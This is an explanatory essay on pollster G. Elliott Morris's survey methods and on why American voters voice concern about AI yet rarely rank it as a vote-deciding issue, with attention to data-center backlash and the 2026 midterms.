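# G. Elliott Morris on AI as an Electoral Issue

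## Morris's work and how polls measure what voters care about

G. Elliott Morris (born 1996) is an American data journalist and pollster. He writes *Strength In Numbers*, a newsletter on US public opinion and elections, and runs an accompanying monthly national survey. Many Americans tell pollsters that artificial intelligence worries them, but few choose it when asked which issue matters most. What this gap means for elections depends a good deal on what different survey questions measure, a subject on which Morris has strong views.

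Morris first drew notice as an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, when his model of the 2018 midterms correctly predicted that Democrats would retake the House of Representatives. He joined *The Economist* that year and worked on its forecast of the 2020 presidential election. In 2023 ABC News hired him to run FiveThirtyEight, the polling and forecasting site that Nate Silver had just left. ABC closed the site in March 2025 and laid off the whole staff. Two months later Morris started *Strength In Numbers*, which shares its name with his 2022 book on how polls work. That October he launched FiftyPlusOne, a website that collects other firms' polls and works to catch bad ones. In *How FiftyPlusOne busted a fake pollster* (2026), Morris and two colleagues explained how they caught one pollster lying about its data.

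Morris prefers to collect his own data. In *Notes on building an independent media and polling ecosystem in 2026*, he wrote that the newsletter had over 72,000 readers, up from about 7,000 a little over a year earlier, and credited the growth to "creating new data, not averaging other people's". He told Thor Benson in *Leading the polls* that an idea for a question had to pass through several layers of bureaucracy at a television network, whereas now he asks pretty much what he wants.

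### The Strength In Numbers/Verasight poll

The new data come mostly from a survey that Morris has run with the polling firm Verasight since May 2025. According to Morris's *Announcing the Strength In Numbers/Verasight U.S. politics poll* (2025), Verasight chooses the sample, dates and weighting, and Morris does the analysis. Together they write about 20 questions a month, and Morris takes at least one from a subscriber.

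For the *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, July 2026 Wave*, Verasight surveyed 1,514 adults over four days. It draws respondents from a standing panel recruited through random postal addresses, random text messages and online targeting. It then weights the answers, counting some people more than others so that the sample matches census figures on age, race, sex, income, education and region, as well as benchmarks for party loyalty and the 2024 vote. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.6 points. That margin covers only chance differences in who was sampled, and in *All polls are models now* (2026), Morris complains that pollsters say too little about other sources of error. He wrote it the day after Chris Pappas won New Hampshire's Democratic Senate primary by 32 points, a race in which one poll had put the lead at 13.

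According to Morris's *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Poll Releases*, anyone can read the monthly reports, which give the overall percentages for every question, but only paying subscribers get the full breakdowns by group. Much of each report covers a fixed set of topics: approval of President Trump overall and on each issue, voting intention for the House, which party people trust on each issue, and which problems they think are most important. Topical questions follow. In July, these covered gas prices, proof of citizenship for voters, and, from a reader, who should pay for the infrastructure behind AI data centers. The reader's question was the only one about AI in that month's survey.

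### Caring about an issue

"Voters care about AI" can mean several things. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about an issue when a pollster asks about it. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to a voter's mind and how much it affects their political judgment. *Priority* is how a voter ranks an issue against others. A *vote-deciding issue* changes whom people vote for, or whether they vote.

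A hypothetical voter, Carol, works the front desk of a dental office and has read that software will soon do her job. If a pollster asks whether AI worries her, she says "very". But she never brings up AI when she talks about politics; she talks about rent and groceries. Given a list of a dozen issues that includes AI, she picks prices, health care and crime. In November she votes against the party in power because her shopping costs more than it used to. Her concern about AI is high, but its salience is low, she gives it no priority, and it has no effect on her vote. A pollster who asked only whether AI worries her would measure her concern accurately but wouldn't learn what decided her vote.

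The issue a voter ranks first also may not affect how they vote. Carol's sister puts health care first, but she has voted Democratic for thirty years and would keep doing so whatever either party did about hospitals. But an issue that only 3% of people put first could swing a close race if those 3% were ready to switch.

### What the questions pick up

A prompted concern question names an issue and asks how worried the respondent is. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 73% said they were concerned about a potential AI threat to human survival. Such questions show how widespread a worry is, including worries that people would not have thought to mention. But respondents can say they are very concerned about every issue, because they don't have to give anything up. Morris's *Strength In Numbers/Verasight Monthly U.S. Politics Poll, February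 2026 Wave* shows how responses can differ when a question includes a tradeoff. After reading that some economists expect mass deportations to raise prices, 59% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned about this. When they had to choose between deportations and lower prices, 49% wanted to pause the deportations.

What people read before a poll question can also change their answers. Morris told Benson about an experiment in one of the first Verasight polls. It used the case of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government had deported to El Salvador. Half the respondents gave their view on mass deportations before reading about the case. The other half read about it first, and their support for the Democratic position was much higher.

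Priority questions make respondents choose between issues. In July 2026, 58% of Morris's sample put prices among their top three problems and 36% called prices the single most important one, well ahead of anything else. Priority questions are a far better guide to politics than concern questions, but respondents can choose only from the issues listed. February's list had eleven options, and July's had a twelfth, "elections and democracy". About 24% put it in their top three, and 14% put it first, the same share as jobs and the economy. Americans presumably already cared about democracy in February, when they could not choose it.

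Other pollsters offer different lists of issues. In the same month, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reported that 28% of likely voters chose threats to democracy and 27% chose the economy. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) adds and drops options as the news changes; 9% chose the SAVE America Act, a proposed election law, when it was first listed. Marquette's list and the two from Morris's polls omit AI, so their results cannot show that voters rank it low. The news outlet Puck (2026) included AI in July, and only 2% of voters made it their first choice, which is evidence that it is a low priority.

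An open-ended question lets respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list, which makes it the closest thing a survey has to a test of salience. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. Twenty-nine percent named the economy, including 15% who named the cost of living. AI does not appear in Pew's chart, which shows only answers that reached 4%. Because people write only a few words about their top concern, this format misses real worries that rank second or third. Someone also has to sort thousands of answers into categories, and choosing the categories is a matter of judgment.

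None of these questions shows directly that an issue decides votes. Some pollsters ask people how much an issue will affect their vote. In July, 21% of respondents told Morris that gas prices would have a great deal of influence, but a loyal Democrat angry about gas prices can say so without ever having considered voting for another party. The McCourtney Institute for Democracy (2026) had 824 registered voters explain in their own words why they preferred one party's candidate for Congress. Their answers are better evidence of what decides votes, though people are good at finding reasons for what they were going to do anyway. Morris relies on election history here. In *Talking (Again) With G. Elliott Morris* (2025), an interview by the economist Paul Krugman, he said that voters' judgments of the recent economy account for 85 to 90% of the swing in presidential elections, and he named inflation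 as the main reason Trump won in 2024.

### The affordability argument

Morris's best-known use of open-ended questions concerns ideology. Analysts usually place voters on a left-right scale by asking whether they support or oppose a series of policies and averaging the answers. In *The hidden axis*, Morris objects that this method covers only the issues in the questionnaire, and that liking a policy is different from voting for a party that campaigns on it. In a February 2026 talk, *Non-ideology in U.S. Politics*, he raised an older problem. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most Americans do not think in ideological terms, and when researchers ask the same people the same issue questions twice, many of the answers look random. Someone who answers twenty questions by tossing a coin will give about ten liberal answers and ten conservative ones, so the analyst will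 count them as a moderate, just like a convinced centrist.

In November 2025, Morris asked 2,038 adults to say in a few words what their "ideal political party" would stand for. He read the answers and sorted the respondents into five groups. He then used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, to list the issues in each answer, score the answer from left to right on economic and on social policy, and rate how ideological it was from 1 to 10.

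| Group | Share of sample | Average strength of ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability and general wellbeing | 38% | 2.90 |
| Right-leaning | 26% | 5.97 |
| Left-leaning | 26% | 5.96 |
| Populist, anti-party or disengaged | 6% | 2.07 |
| Explicitly moderate or mixed | 4% | 2.89 |

People in the largest group wrote things like "Affordability" and "Work for the people". Only 4% described anything like a centrist party. Morris concludes that most so-called moderates are people without an ideology whom the usual method places in the middle, and that a party wins them by improving their lives rather than by adjusting its position. He thinks whoever wins the affordability voters will win the next election. In the same poll, 54% said the Democratic Party doesn't understand people like them, 55% said the same of the Republicans, and only a third were happy with the parties on offer.

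Morris's argument is persuasive about moderates but somewhat overstated about everyone else. He writes that "most Americans" want this kind of party, but the figure is 38%, and his left-leaning and right-leaning groups add up to 52%. In the talk he says "plurality", which the data support. The order of the questions also matters. He asked about the ideal party at the end of a survey that, as Morris's *New poll* (2025) shows, also covered prices, health care and food aid, and his own deportation experiment suggests that earlier questions can affect answers to later ones. He also reports that affordability voters sit slightly left of center, but some of that lean comes from his instructions to GPT-5.1, which said to place answers like "helping the people" on the economic left.

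The February talk, at the political analytics firm BlueLabs, was largely about whether a machine can be trusted with this sort of reading. To check, Morris coded 200 answers by hand. He and the model agreed on the issue category 96% of the time, and their numerical scores differed by an average of 0.8 points. Since the ideological groups score about three points above the others, errors of that size would not erase the pattern. He also found that people who gave more ideological answers tended to know more about politics, as one would expect if the score measures something real. Morris wants to use AI only to read what people wrote. In *AI can't replace polling* (2025), he rejects using it in place of respondents.

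### What this means for a new issue

Morris does not apply the argument to AI in either the article or the talk, so what follows is inference from his method.

Prompted answers about AI deserve less weight because the subject is new and technical, and many people will be forming a view on the spot. Morris's *How to update your beliefs with new polling data* (2026) reports that just 11% of Americans want an AI data center in their town. That result is lopsided enough to be meaningful, but we can't tell from it how many of the rest had thought about data centers before. Asking the same people again a few months later would help separate settled opinions from random answers.

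Open-ended questions have the opposite fault, because they could miss AI even where it matters. If a large share of voters think about politics in terms of bills and paychecks, they will tend to experience AI as a higher electricity bill or a lost job. Once the dental office lets her go, Carol would write "jobs", and a human or machine coder would file her answer under the economy. The validation can't show whether the model handles rare issues well, because an issue that turns up in 2% of answers would appear only about four times in a sample of 200.

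Morris himself also argues that low salience can change quickly. He told Krugman that the salience of health care shifted within weeks around the passage of Trump's 2025 budget law, and that a party should plan for what opinion will be on election day, not what polls show now. He wants politicians to take up an issue before it becomes a top concern. But *Crowding Out & Partisan Issue Priorities*, the Searchlight Institute's reply to Morris on a related question, argues that independents already see the Democrats as a party with too many causes and no clear priority, and that this crowds out affordability, an issue on which voters are closer to the party. A party that took up AI as one more cause would have the same problem, unless it could make AI part of the argument about prices.

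## Why many voters worry about AI but few rank it first

Morris hardly discussed AI in two 2026 conversations with Krugman about what was moving voters. *G. Elliott Morris on Vibes and the Midterms* (2026), recorded on May 13, covers tariffs, deportations, health premiums, gas prices and the war with Iran but does not mention AI. In *The Midterms!* (2026), recorded on October 1 with the elections writer David Nir, AI came up only near the end, when Krugman asked whether data centers would matter.

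In an October conversation on the *Paul Krugman Podcast*, Morris called data centers "the biggest land use issue right now" and said they were dramatically unpopular. He connected them to his September survey, in which 38% of respondents said Democrats care more about people like them and 26% said Republicans do. He guessed that people who see Trump hosting tech billionaires and scolding towns for rejecting data centers would conclude that the president's party doesn't care about them, though the survey question doesn't mention AI.

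Morris did not say why people who worry about AI rank it low, but his guess suggests one way it could still matter. A voter may change her opinion of Republicans after deciding that they side with tech billionaires, and still put prices first when a pollster asks her to rank issues.

His monthly poll doesn't settle the matter either. July's only AI question was about who should pay for data center infrastructure, so it didn't measure concern or priority. In a separate March survey of 3,846 people, Verasight (2026) asked about AI more directly and found that 78% expected it to raise unemployment and 90% wanted at least some government regulation of it. Other pollsters' questions are needed to explain why such views don't make AI a priority for voters.

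### From 81% to 2%

The highest figures come from questions about AI alone. For example, Katie Harbath of the advisory firm Duco Experts reported in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That is easy to agree with, especially since the plan includes protecting jobs.

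Emerson asked voters in July whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Navigator Research, a polling group, asked about policy priorities in September. The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3 to name their top two issues. In a July poll for Puck, Echelon Insights asked for the biggest issue and the next biggest.

| Pollster | What respondents had to do | Result for AI |
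|---|---|---|
| Harbath | Rate the importance of a clear AI plan | 81% essential or important |
| Emerson | Say whether they feel more concern or more excitement | 63% more concerned |
| Navigator | Name policy priorities | 16% |
| The Argument | Name their two top issues | 6% |
| Echelon for Puck | Name the biggest issue, then the second | 2% first, 4% first or second |

These results are consistent because respondents have to give up more to choose AI in the questions further down the table. Navigator's 16% is higher than the two figures below it partly because wanting the government to work on an issue is a weaker commitment than calling it the country's biggest.

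Reported concern also depends on the question asked. When Blue Rose Research (2026), the polling firm led by David Shor, asked how people felt about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic, about twice the 18% who were optimistic, but 29% were not sure. So Emerson's result does not show that 63% of voters have a settled fear of AI.

The share of people who rank an issue first depends partly on how a survey groups issues. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from Washington University in St. Louis, tracked what Americans named as the most important problem in survey waves up to May 2025. Inflation came first in every wave, with between 6.1% and 7.5%, partly because the researchers counted "economy" and "cost of living" separately. In Morris's July poll, where one option covered prices, 36% put it first. An issue that 2% of people rank first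 is minor in either survey, but it is much further behind the top issue in Morris's.

### Extinction and the top two issues

The Argument's poll is the most revealing of these because it measured both fear of AI and the priority given to it among the same voters. It found that 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

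About 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both think extinction likely and treat AI as a top political issue. That is 2 out of 27, or roughly 7%, of those who think extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. So people who expect AI to end the human race seem hardly more likely than voters overall to treat it as a top issue.

Rounding could change how believers compare with other voters. If the true figures were 26.5% and 25.5%, the overlap would be 1 point; if they were 27.5% and 24.5%, it would be 3. The share of believers who prioritize AI could therefore be between about 4% and 11%. At 4%, they would choose AI about half as often as other voters do, and at 11%, more than twice as often. Even at 11%, about nine in ten believers would put two other issues first.

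If 2 points of the 6% who prioritize AI come from people who think extinction is likely, the other 4 come from people who don't. Most voters who prioritize AI probably have something else in mind, most likely jobs. A campaign that talked mainly about extinction would speak to a large group that doesn't vote on AI and might miss much of the small group that cares most.

The 25% may mean what they say and still rank other issues higher. "Likely" is a broad term, and The Argument itself describes these voters more loosely, as people who think humanity "could go extinct". A voter who expects the danger in fifty years can reasonably want cheaper groceries first, while one who expects it in five may think no candidate for Congress can do anything about it. People also fear nuclear war without voting on it. The poll does show that convincing more people of the danger would not, by itself, do much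 to raise AI's rank.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain the result by arguing that AI's danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they don't see its effects in their own lives.

### A low rank that is rising

In January 2026 Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance. It also found that AI had risen more over the previous year than any other issue.

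Both findings have appeared in the press, sometimes one without the other. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion, citing Blue Rose's polling. That result is compatible with AI ranking 29th of 39 issues, since guns, climate change and abortion could all be among the ten below it. Passing those three is still striking for a new issue.

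A rise from a low base also looks larger than it is. AI has much more room to climb than prices, which are already at the top of most lists. Navigator's 16% for AI in September was more than double its December figure, which must have been under 8%. Issues seldom keep growing that fast, and the people most easily worried about AI have presumably come first. If the share did keep doubling every nine months, AI would be one of the leading issues by the 2028 election.

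The Verge quoted an observer of the campaigns as saying that pollsters often remark that no other issue has climbed the rankings so quickly. This is secondhand, though the Blue Rose and Navigator numbers are consistent with it. AI's current rank is the better guide to the 2026 election, since people vote with the priorities they have, but its rise matters more to a party deciding what to say over the next two years.

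### Is the worry shallow?

One explanation for the gap is that the concern is shallow. People say AI worries them because a pollster has brought it up, and then they stop thinking about it.

*Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*, an unsigned roundup of polls that Morris's site FiftyPlusOne published in February 2026, offers some evidence for this. In a survey by YouGov and *The Economist*, 31% of Americans said they had never used AI, including 12% who had never seen anyone else use it either. Echelon Insights found that people expected AI to do more good than harm to work, but Cygnal, polling the same month, found that 62% of likely voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while 9% expected the reverse. People may distinguish between the quality of work and the number of jobs. But these also look like the answers of people who haven't thought much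 about the subject, and the 29% who told Blue Rose they weren't sure may have been more candid about that.

Still, opinion on AI has shifted more than shallow opinion usually does. In April 2023, as FiftyPlusOne notes, Ipsos asked whether the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, and Americans split 43% to 42%. In January 2026, they agreed by 72% to 18%. If most people were answering at random, as Converse suspected they often do, the totals would barely change. Support rose 29 points, so something changed many people's minds, even if it was only a run of bad news.

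The Quinnipiac University Poll found in March that people were using AI more but that their opinion of it had worsened. Seven in ten expected it to cut jobs, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. If the concern came mainly from ignorance, rising use should have started to reduce it.

Discussing consumer sentiment with Krugman in May, Morris said analysts shouldn't dismiss people's reported anxiety just because economic models can't explain it. He trusts the respondents over the models. By the same standard, a low rank for AI is no reason to dismiss voters' concern about it.

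Voters' worry about AI appears to be real but vague. Most people dislike the direction AI is taking, and many don't know how it will affect them.

### What crowds AI out

The other explanation is that people worry about AI but worry more about other things. Morris's work on prices is useful here, although he was not writing about AI. In May he estimated that prices were about 15% higher than they would have been with 2% inflation since the pandemic. In October he told Krugman that around 70% of people in his polling faced significant hardship from inflation. He also said that about half of Americans report not getting news every week. Those people still see the price of milk and gasoline, but much of what is alarming about AI reaches the public through news they don't follow.

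Crowding out should affect some voters more than others, and The Argument's *Is caring about democracy a luxury belief?* shows such a pattern. Voters who are safest from economic trouble are the most likely to prioritize abstract threats, such as threats to democracy for Harris voters and immigration for Trump voters. Affordability matters most to younger, poorer and less educated voters. Quinnipiac found that Gen Z is also the most pessimistic generation about AI and jobs. Young voters may therefore have both the strongest fears about AI at work and the most pressing reasons to focus on something else. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two findings come from different surveys.

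Prices can't be the whole explanation, because voters also rank most other issues above AI. If prices were all that kept AI from the top, it would be a common second choice. In the Echelon poll for Puck, 2% put AI first and only another 2% put it second. Blue Rose's ranking had 28 issues ahead of AI, and they can't all be about the cost of living.

Between December 2025 and September 2026, AI's share in Navigator's polls more than doubled, even though prices also became a bigger problem. By May, inflation had reached 3.8%, and Morris said Trump was losing ground on prices very fast. If voters had a fixed amount of attention and prices were taking more of it, AI's share should have fallen. AI may have gained at the expense of some third issue, or people may have begun to see it as part of their money troubles. The same observer told The Verge that voters may not mention AI spontaneously, but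 that concerns about prices and jobs are "very salient" once someone connects them to AI.

Some voters may also leave AI off their lists because they don't see what an election could do about it. In a January Fox News poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly, but 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate it, up from 59% in April 2023. The Verge reported that candidates often don't differ clearly on AI, which gives even worried voters good reason to choose on other issues.

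*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* offers experimental evidence that politicians might not be able to make AI a higher priority for voters by talking about it more. The researchers showed people in several countries competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives moved policy preferences in the expected directions, but they made people less willing to take political action, and support for the most extreme petitions fell. The researchers suggest that people react differently to a technology with such uncertain effects than they did to earlier economic shocks, and that politicians therefore have a reason to avoid the subject. Signing a petition isn't the same as ranking an issue or casting a vote, so the result doesn't rule out that a good campaign would work. But it is evidence against the idea that a large bloc of worried voters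 is waiting for someone to mention AI.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public doesn't treat an issue as important, elites and institutions decide the policy. It predicts that AI policy will favor faster development unless many more people mobilize, given the strength of the technology lobby and the Trump administration's position. Candidates avoid a subject that doesn't seem to win votes, so voters see no difference between them on AI, and the issue stays a low priority. In the discussion of The Argument's poll, Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change this.

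## What could make AI decide votes, and what the 2026 midterms showed

In October 2026, Morris told Krugman that Trump had publicly taken "very unpopular stances on the policies that Americans notice the most", and that this might be the simplest explanation for the midterm result he expected. In their conversations that year, Morris didn't name an event that would make AI decide votes, but his explanation suggests that a politician loses votes over an issue when people notice it, dislike what he is doing about it and can see that he is the one doing it. Most worries about AI don't meet all three conditions. Data centers come closer because they are large and unpopular, they usually need a politician's approval, and Trump had posted "Let data reign!"

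Morris expected Democrats to win for reasons that had little to do with AI. In May he told Krugman that anger about prices, if it lasted, would produce a Democratic landslide big enough to overcome Republican gerrymandering. By October his model gave Democrats a 99% chance of taking the House, based on a polling lead of about 8 points. Nir said that being on the wrong side of data centers could lose a candidate a close race. Morris only linked the issue to his survey question about which party cares more about people like you. He added that the answers swing back and forth between elections as people turn against whoever is in power.

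His other commentary fits this. In a newsletter roundup nine weeks before the election, Morris (2026) mentioned data centers only in the title of a linked poll. In an April summary for *The Strength In Numbers Podcast with G. Elliott Morris*, he described the voters who disapproved of Trump but were still open to persuasion. An issue has to move voters like these to decide an election, but two-thirds of them already named the economy, prices or health care as their top issue, and 3% named crime.

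### Lost jobs

Suppose Carol's dental office does replace her with software. Before that changes her vote, she has to blame AI rather than the dentist, decide that the government could have done something about it, and find a candidate who would. Some laid-off workers would drop out at each step, and if half got through each one, only one in eight would vote on the issue.

Large enough job losses could make up for that. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) includes a warning that there would be a "real populist backlash" if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people thought AI was the cause. That is more than three million workers, and many who kept their jobs would start to worry about losing them. As Axios notes, technology executives have themselves been predicting mass job loss, which makes it easier for laid-off workers to blame AI.

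Morris told Krugman that changes in employment, income and growth have had very little correlation with midterm results, though they do help predict presidential ones. A wave of AI layoffs would therefore probably affect votes more in 2028 than in a midterm. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because by then the disruption will have become personal. The disruption it predicts is plausible, but Carol could vote against the party in power when she lost her job without having a view on AI policy.

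### Electricity bills

Data centers use a great deal of power. If supply doesn't keep up, prices rise for everyone else on the grid, so the increase affects many more households than a lost job does. Customers see it every month and may punish the officials who set the rates or welcomed the developers.

According to GZERO Media, US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in demand. Their share of the price increase may differ, because electricity bills also cover fuel, power lines and repairs. Candidates can still campaign on the issue without knowing that share.

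Several candidates ran on the issue in 2025. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, connected data centers with Democratic victories in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Georgia is the most useful case because its elections were for offices that control electricity prices. Morris (2025), in *Seven data-driven lessons from the 2025 elections*, noted that Democrats did better in Georgia than elsewhere and took this as a sign that the economy mattered most that year. He attributed about 90% of the swing between the parties since 2024 to inflation alone.

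Goldman and Morris could both be right, because data centers can raise voters' bills and voters can then punish incumbents for it. Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, expected a similarly indirect effect in 2026. He told GZERO Media that AI would be "background music", making people more anxious about the economy without becoming the campaign's main subject.

### A data center down the road

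When a developer wants to build a data center, a county board usually has to vote on the zoning. Neighbors turn up to object, and every board member's vote goes on the record. Residents therefore know what they oppose and whom to blame, which removes the hardest steps in Carol's case. Heatmap reported that primary voters in Stokes County, North Carolina, defeated two county commissioners who had voted for a data center's zoning only days earlier.

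Yet living near a data center doesn't seem to be what turns people against them. A Pew poll from April, which Axios cites, found that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to what people think of them. Fortune (2026) also reported a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners in which only 8% of opponents lived near one, but that figure means little by itself, because few Americans of any opinion may live near one.

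Living near a data center may instead make people more willing to act on an opinion they share with the rest of the country. Someone in Ohio who dislikes data centers might tell a pollster so, but go to a zoning meeting only when one is being built nearby. Many more people are about to have one built nearby. Pew found that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, whereas 87% of existing ones are in urban areas.

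### Candidates who disagree

An issue can't decide a race if the candidates agree on it. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a growing number of ads as evidence of conflict. In these ads, candidates from both parties present voters with a choice by portraying their opponents as indifferent to communities' concerns.

Desjardins and Anderson presented opposition to data centers as something that unites voters who disagree on most other subjects. But if that position is so popular, a candidate on the other side has a strong reason to switch, and once he does, voters can no longer use the issue to choose between the candidates.

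Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed his position on data centers. Morris recalled that a year earlier Abbott had been approving a project for Oracle and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. By October Abbott was issuing executive orders in favor of moratoriums, and new projects needed a "special approval", which Morris said just meant delays. Nir told Krugman that Abbott would never have done this unless he was afraid of the issue. If Nir is right, data centers affected a governor's policy before anyone had voted, an effect that surveys of voters' reasons would not measure.

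### The social media precedent

Americans have disliked social media for about a decade. Parents complain about it and politicians in both parties denounce it, but it has had very little effect on elections. The same could easily happen with AI, with people criticizing it to pollsters while using it every day.

People were using AI more in 2026 even as their opinion of it fell, as happened with social media. This is a good reason not to expect general unease about AI to decide elections.

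The comparison with social media is weaker for data centers. People's use of social media doesn't noticeably raise their neighbors' electricity bills. It also never required a county zoning permit, so there was no local official to remove and no project to stop. Much of the harm people see in social media happens at home, where they may blame their children or themselves.

Job losses fall in between. They would do far more harm than anything people blame on social media, but there is no single decision to vote on, and a displaced worker could reasonably blame an employer, a technology company or the president.

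### What people have against data centers

Opposition to AI data centers rose fast in 2026. Emerson College Polling put it at 42% in December 2025 and 63% the following July. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed about 1,300 adults in late winter and about as many in early summer, and found a rise from 49% to 61%, which is much too large to be chance with samples of that size. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), published by Gallup, reported that seven in ten opposed building one locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed.

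Many of these opinions are still new. In Pew's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, Kennedy (2026) found that the share of people who thought data centers were bad for the environment and energy costs had grown since January, but many people were still unsure or knew little about them.

In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers grew while views of AI itself held steady, so growing dislike of AI can't explain the increase. Existing dislike of AI could still explain it if people had only recently begun to connect AI with data centers.

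An experiment at the University of Virginia supports the view that opposition to data centers expresses disapproval of the AI industry. Nir made the same point to Krugman, saying that voters were using data centers to take a stand against technology oligarchs and against "AI being shoved into every last corner of our lives". Morris's guess about voters who watch Trump entertain billionaires also depends on people associating data centers with the industry.

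In research at Harvard, described by the university's Salata Institute, the political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere compared people's beliefs about what a data center would do with whether they supported one. Those who expected it to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than those who expected it to raise them. But people who expect higher bills may also expect pollution and a worse place to live, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of those expectations with the effect of prices. When Ansolabehere accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life together, the effect of electricity prices fell by about half. Expectations about quality of life in the community mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

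The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The Harvard comparison includes only beliefs about local effects. Someone who distrusts AI companies will probably also expect a data center to make the town worse, so that distrust would appear in this analysis as concern about quality of life. Pew's finding about distance also supports the Virginia reading. If opposition came mainly from local effects, people who live near a data center should have noticeably different views from people who don't.

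But opposition to data centers also depends on the terms of the project, not only on people's view of the industry. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reported that AI companies could soften support for statewide moratoriums by covering the related electricity costs and reducing harm to the local environment. Many opponents, then, distrust the industry enough to expect the worst of a project, but would still accept one on better terms. A good offer from a developer could therefore reduce the anger that a candidate relies on.

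### The results in November

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control. All three winners had campaigned on a hard line against data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gioino (2026), in *‘People really effing hate data centers’*, called data centers the midterms' affordability issue and named Amy Acton, Sherrod Brown and Abdul El-Sayed among the Democrats who campaigned against them.

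Some writers quickly drew a strong conclusion from the vote. Two days afterward, Mansoor (2026) argued in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that voters had fought back against technology oligarchs. Talking Points Memo published *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

The backlash may well have helped, but these victories are poor evidence for it. Democrats entered October leading by about 8 points, mostly because of Trump and prices, and in a year like that a party wins difficult races whatever its candidates say about zoning. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with Democrats in similar places who didn't. Texas is especially weak evidence because Abbott had also supported moratoriums, and his party still lost the office.

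The side opposing data centers reportedly won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November. These places were not typical, because an issue seldom reaches the ballot unless somebody has organized around it. But a national swing toward one party can't account for such a lopsided result on an issue that doesn't split neatly along party lines.

Yet when the polling firm Cygnal looked at what drove people's votes, only 1% named AI. A headline from the same election reported that 56% of voters cited AI in their vote.

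The gap comes mostly from wording. A voter can cite many influences, including some that only confirmed a choice she had already made, but to say what *drove* her vote she has to pick the one that mattered most. A question that names AI can also draw answers that are, in Morris's words, "quickly conjured from the front of the mind" (*Two new polls show learning about Trump's policies moves public opinion*, 2025).

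So 56% is believable as the share of voters who had AI somewhere in mind, but not as the share whose votes it decided. The 1% figure is much closer to the second share, though probably too low, because it leaves out people who voted based on their electricity bills and told the pollster their issue was "prices".

### Why a ballot measure gives a different answer

A simple model shows how voters can reject data centers in 40 of 41 places yet hardly mention AI when they explain their votes. For each issue, let *d* be +1 if a voter prefers the Democrat's position, −1 if he prefers the Republican's, and 0 if he sees no difference. Let *w* be how much the issue matters to him. He adds up *w* × *d* across all issues and votes Democratic if the total is above zero.

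Ray, a hypothetical Republican, gives prices a weight of 5, immigration 4 and data centers 2. He prefers the Republican on the first two and the Democrat on data centers, so his total is −5 − 4 + 2 = −7, and he votes Republican. The same ballot has a measure on whether to allow a data center in the county. The measure involves only one issue, so the weight no longer matters, and Ray votes no.

If Ray's county has 600 Republicans and 400 Democrats, and 350 voters from each party oppose the data center, the data center loses 700 to 300. The Republican who supported it still wins 600 to 400, because everyone votes for their own party's candidate. If a pollster then asked people what drove their votes for a candidate, almost no one would mention data centers, because the issue didn't change those votes.

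A lopsided result on a ballot measure therefore shows which side people are on, but not what they would give up for it. For Ray to switch parties over data centers, he would have to give them a weight of more than 9, or stop preferring the Republican on another issue. In a primary, candidates from the same party tend to agree on prices and immigration, so those issues cancel out and a weight of 2 on data centers is enough to decide his vote. This may be why the backlash could remove two commissioners in Stokes County but barely show up in a poll about the general election.

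If all of Cygnal's 1% had switched parties in the same direction, the margin would have moved by two points, since each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. But most of them were probably going to vote that way already. If a quarter of them switched, the margin moved by half a point, which would decide the races Nir had in mind only if they were very close.

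## Which party could own the AI issue

Morris has never predicted that either party will own AI. He came closest in October, when his guess about Trump and the tech billionaires imagined voters deciding that "maybe the Democrats do now" care about people like them. Morris said Democrats had done badly in 2024 on the survey question behind that guess. They led on it by September 2026, but 22% said neither party cares most, and 7% said both care equally. Morris told Krugman he might change the wording, because someone could choose "equally" to mean that neither party cares at all.

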